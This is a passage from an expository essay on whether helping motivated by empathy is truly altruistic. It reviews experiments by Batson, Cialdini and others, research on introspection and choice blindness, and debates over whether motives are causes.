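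Batson's group replied in 1989 with experiments in which some participants expected to watch a film that would soon put them in a good mood, so they didn't need to help in order to cheer up. Those with high empathy still helped more. John Dovidio, Judith Allen and David Schroeder separated the motives more clearly in 1990. Their participants felt empathy for a woman because of one problem, then had a chance to help her with either that problem or a different one. Helping with either should make a sad person feel better, but high empathy increased helping only with the problem that had aroused the empathy. Similarly, if Ana only wanted to cheer herself up, collecting her uncle's post would work as well as easing his pain.

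These results are strong evidence that sadness isn't the whole explanation, though it may still play a part. The unexpected money may also have distracted Cialdini's participants from the victim, which would weaken an altruistic motive as well as a selfish one. By 1997, Cialdini accepted that Batson had provided credible evidence of selflessness, and then proposed a new explanation for that evidence.

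### Is the other person part of the self?

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues suggest that people who take someone else's perspective begin to see more of themselves in that person, a feeling they call *oneness*. They argue that if oneness is what leads people to help, helping may not be selfless, because the helper is partly benefiting herself.

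In their first study, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and then imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose from seven options, from no help to a rent-free home, which the researchers weighted by cost. The students also rated their empathic concern. To measure oneness, the researchers asked how much they would use the word "we" to describe the relationship, and which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented it.

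| Person evicted | Help offered (0 to 8.3) | Empathic concern (1 to 7) | Oneness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near stranger | 1.20 | 3.04 | 1.52 |
| Acquaintance | 4.13 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| Good friend | 6.63 | 4.21 | 4.52 |
| Close relative | 6.89 | 4.50 | 4.57 |

Help correlated with empathic concern (0.45), but more strongly with oneness (0.76). Once the researchers took oneness into account, empathic concern no longer significantly predicted help. Oneness by itself accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in help, and empathic concern for less than 0.5 per cent.

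They found the same pattern in a second study of 74 students, who imagined that the person had died and left two children without a home. A third study, of 263 students, repeated both stories and added one about someone who needed to make a phone call. In each case, empathic concern was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included oneness in the analysis.

The table gives some support to Cialdini's view. People offered much more help to a friend than to an acquaintance, although they reported no more empathic concern for the friend, so concern cannot explain the difference. But oneness may not explain it either, because people also think they owe more to their friends and relatives, and expect more from them in return. If Ana chose two overlapping circles for herself and her uncle, she might be reporting that she had promised him things, that he had brought her up, or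 that she loved him.

The participants also only said what they would do. Cialdini's group stress that the students rated feelings they had at the time, but nobody had lost a home, and the students could offer an imaginary friend a spare room without having to provide it. Batson's group tested oneness in 1997 with a student whom the participants believed to be in real need. The researchers manipulated empathy through instructions, and told some participants that the student attended their own university and others that she attended a rival one. High empathy increased helping in both cases, and none of three measures of merging explained the increase.

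In *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?*, Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues answered that a proper test has to measure the plausible selfish alternatives well and check whether empathy still predicts helping once the effects of all of them have been removed. This is a demanding standard, and it could lead to the wrong answer if oneness is part of caring about someone, because removing the effect of oneness would then remove some of the concern the test is meant to detect.

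It is also unclear why oneness should make a motive selfish. Cialdini's group accept that people who feel at one with someone don't confuse that person's body or situation with their own. So Ana knows that the pain is in her uncle's hip and that stopping it won't make her own hip more comfortable. If she still wants it to stop, and not for the sake of anything else, her motive is intrinsic and about him. The researchers point out that relatives share genes, which may explain why people evolved to care about their families, but it doesn't follow that Ana wants to preserve her genes.

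### Can an experiment exclude every selfish motive?

Batson tested the selfish explanations of helping one at a time. Cialdini's group object that different motives may operate in different settings. People might help out of sadness in the experiment on guilt and out of guilt in the experiment on sadness. Each result would then exclude one selfish motive in one setting without ruling out egoism as a whole. The objection is reasonable, and the best response is to remove several motives in the same experiment.

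In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that Batson had refuted some simple versions of egoism, but that an egoist could always suggest a subtler internal reward. For example, the women who could have walked away from Elaine might have expected the memory of her to keep troubling them if they did. Sober and Wilson concluded that neither the experiments nor the traditional philosophical arguments had settled the matter.

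They offered an evolutionary argument instead. Suppose a father wants only to feel good, and looks after his child because he believes that doing so will make him feel good. He may neglect the child whenever he doubts that belief. A father who also wants the child to be well for its own sake does not depend on that belief. Natural selection should favour the second father's motives, because they produce care more reliably. The strength rule gives this argument some support, since a merely instrumental motive weakens with every doubt about the means. Stephen Stich replied that evolution could have produced egoists who are equally reliable parents, because their belief that caring for their children benefits them is almost impossible to shake.

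Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder argued in 2010 that Batson had not yet proved that altruism exists, but had made real progress by excluding several of the most plausible alternatives. If an egoist proposes a new alternative, psychologists can test that too. In 2009, Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker reported a test of the suggestion about troubling memories. They told some participants that they would soon forget the person in need, and others that they would remember her. Participants with high empathy helped in both cases.

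An egoist can always propose another selfish motive to explain a result, but defenders of almost any scientific theory can make similar adjustments. Someone who explains the first experiment by distress, the next by guilt and a third by sadness has explained each result only after seeing it. The empathy-altruism hypothesis predicted most of the results in advance, which is a reason to prefer it, even though no finite number of experiments could exclude every imaginable selfish motive.

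### Later tests of the empathy instructions

Another worry concerns the instructions that many of these experiments used to vary empathy, which asked some participants to imagine how the victim felt and others to remain objective. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, combined 177 results from 85 papers to measure the effects of such instructions. Compared with no instructions, asking people to remain objective reduced their empathic concern, but asking them to imagine the victim's feelings did not significantly increase it. In an earlier experiment that they describe, people who received no instructions already rated their concern at 5.67 out of 7, and those who tried to remain objective still rated it at 5.07. Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets (2025), in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*,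 report a similar asymmetry for short online exercises.

So the "high empathy" groups in these experiments were probably reacting much as people normally do, while the "low empathy" groups were holding their sympathy back. This complicates the comparison, because an experimenter who asks participants to stay detached may also suggest to them that it is all right not to help. The instructions could then reduce helping for a reason other than lower empathy.

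McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, report a preregistered replication of the 1986 experiment on blame, with 280 undergraduates, that was only partly successful. The instructions mostly changed reported empathy as expected, but neither the instructions nor participants' beliefs about whether anyone would know significantly changed how much people helped. People who felt more empathy did help more, but they may have differed from the others in other ways too, so this correlation is much weaker evidence than an effect of the instructions would have been. McCauley and colleagues suggest that students may have changed since 1986, and say that it remains unclear when taking someone's perspective leads people to help.

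Altruism still explains Batson's results as a whole better than any single selfish motive does. But most of the classic experiments were small, and psychologists have since learned that small studies often give misleading results. We would learn more from repeating the Elaine experiment with several hundred people in each group than from proposing another rival hypothesis.

### What people say about their reasons

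Asking people why they acted may not reveal their motives. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and, when asked, give a plausible explanation much as an observer would.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. From left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the shoppers chose them. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson also discussed research by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The people in those studies insisted that the presence of others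 had made no difference.

The stocking study shows that people can be wrong about what influenced them, but position was not a motive, since no shopper wanted a pair *because* it was on the right. Similarly, a sunny day might make Ana more willing to visit without her knowing it, and she could still know that she is going to see her uncle.

Critics also questioned whether the shoppers were wrong about their reasons. Ben Newell and David Shanks point out that people usually look along a row from left to right. A shopper might keep the latest pair unless it seems worse than the one before, and so tend to choose a pair on the right. She would be comparing quality, as she said, and position would matter only because it set the order in which she looked. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's participants each saw only one version of an experiment, so they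 could not compare versions as the researchers could. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report accurately on what they are attending to at the time, and go wrong mainly when a later "why" question requires them to infer the answer.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more direct way to detect made-up reasons. In their 2005 experiment, 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, he used sleight of hand to give them the other face. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including participants who later claimed to have suspected something, the figure was no more than 26 per cent.

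Participants who missed the switch explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. When the researchers compared explanations of real and switched choices, they found no clear differences in how certain, detailed or emotional they were. Johansson and Hall called the effect *choice blindness*. In 2012, they and Thomas Strandberg extended it to moral opinions. They asked 160 people to fill in a questionnaire, then secretly reversed the wording of two statements. When participants reread their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for it.

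The man who cited the earrings was clearly not reporting what had moved him, but it is less clear what this implies about people who explain choices they did make. We can't tell true explanations from false ones by how they sound, though many explanations of real choices could still be accurate. A participant with no reason to suspect a trick may also assume that he misremembered his choice and look for what he must have liked about the face in his hand.

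How carefully people examine their choices also affects whether they notice a switch. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, but in some trials an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had made their choice. In those trials, participants noticed about 80 per cent of the switches.

Ana decided on Tuesday to visit her uncle, looked up the buses and turned down the cinema. If someone told her she had chosen the cinema, she would not start giving reasons for that choice, so she is a fairly reliable source on what she was trying to do. She is less reliable on whether she wanted her uncle to be comfortable for his own sake or wanted to avoid feeling guilty, because either motive would have led to the same plans. The 1981 experiment was designed to answer that kind of question without relying on people's reports of their motives.

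### Are motives causes at all?

These experiments all depend on the assumption that there is a motive to find. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) question that assumption for the broad motives that psychologists often cite, such as the need to belong or the need for competence. They argue that saying people explore because they need to master their environment names a tendency without explaining how it arises, so the need is a "black box".

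Murayama and Jach illustrate the alternative with a model of how people look for information. An agent notices a gap in what it knows, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill the gap, and looks for the answer if the estimate is high enough. Finding the answer is rewarding, which makes the agent value similar information more. It also reveals new gaps, so the agent keeps going. No part of the model represents a desire to master the environment, though an observer would say the agent had one. Murayama and Jach think that broad human motives of this kind are also descriptions that people apply to regularities in behaviour and experience, and that underlying processes cause those regularities.

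Sheldon and Ryan reply that an agent would not care about a gap in its knowledge unless it already wanted to know something. They add that broad goals can organise the details of behaviour, as when the goal of becoming a researcher shapes what someone does every day. Schuetze and Rutten agree that broad motives are labels, but object that Murayama and Jach's model replaces one black box with another, since it does not explain why information is rewarding. Murayama and Jach accept that their model contains something like a motive to seek rewarding information, but think this is still progress because that motive is narrower and researchers can analyse it further.

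Scarantino (2025) argues in *Motivational constructs* that motives are causes. On a common account of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first is a way of changing the second. If making people thirstier changes how much they drink, thirst is a cause of drinking, however the brain produces it. He adds that if lower-level explanations always deprived higher-level ones of their causal role, computational processes would not be causes either, and perhaps only subatomic particles would cause anything. He objects to the need for competence as a construct because it covers too much. A student exploring possible degrees and a rat exploring a maze probably have little in common.

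In their response, Murayama and Jach compare broad motives to the equator or the average person, which are useful in explanations but don't directly cause anything. They also doubt that experimenters can change a broad motive by itself. If teachers give pupils more freedom and the pupils work harder, we know the teachers' behaviour had an effect, but not that it worked by satisfying a need for autonomy.

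This last point also applies to the research on empathy. An instruction to remain objective may change several things at once, and psychologists disagreed about whether oneness was an alternative to concern or part of it. Murayama and Jach describe the same difficulty in deciding whether to control for self-esteem when studying the need for competence, since self-esteem might be part of that need. But Scarantino is right that a motive can be a cause even if it has a lower-level explanation. In Davidson's example, a structural defect makes a bridge collapse, even though the defect consists of the arrangement of the bridge's atoms.

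Ana's motives are also much narrower than a need to belong. Her wish for her uncle to be comfortable on Saturday is closer to what Murayama and Jach call a goal. A goal affects how rewarding an outcome is, just as hunger makes food more rewarding. They say their criticism does not directly apply to goals, though they would like to know how people come to adopt them. On Scarantino's account, calling this wish operative can be a causal claim even if many smaller processes carry the wish out.

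If we instead took all motives to be descriptions of such processes, some claims about which motive was operative would still be true and others false. If nothing in the processes that led to Ana's visit was sensitive to the will, it would be false that she went for the money, even if a neighbour thought she did. But sometimes there might be no answer to which motive was operative. Ana may never have been able to relieve her own distress without making her uncle comfortable, and the processes that moved her may not have distinguished between the two. If an experimenter then offered her an easy way to relieve her distress without helping him, her choice would show what she wanted once she could have one without the other, but it might not show which she had been acting on before.
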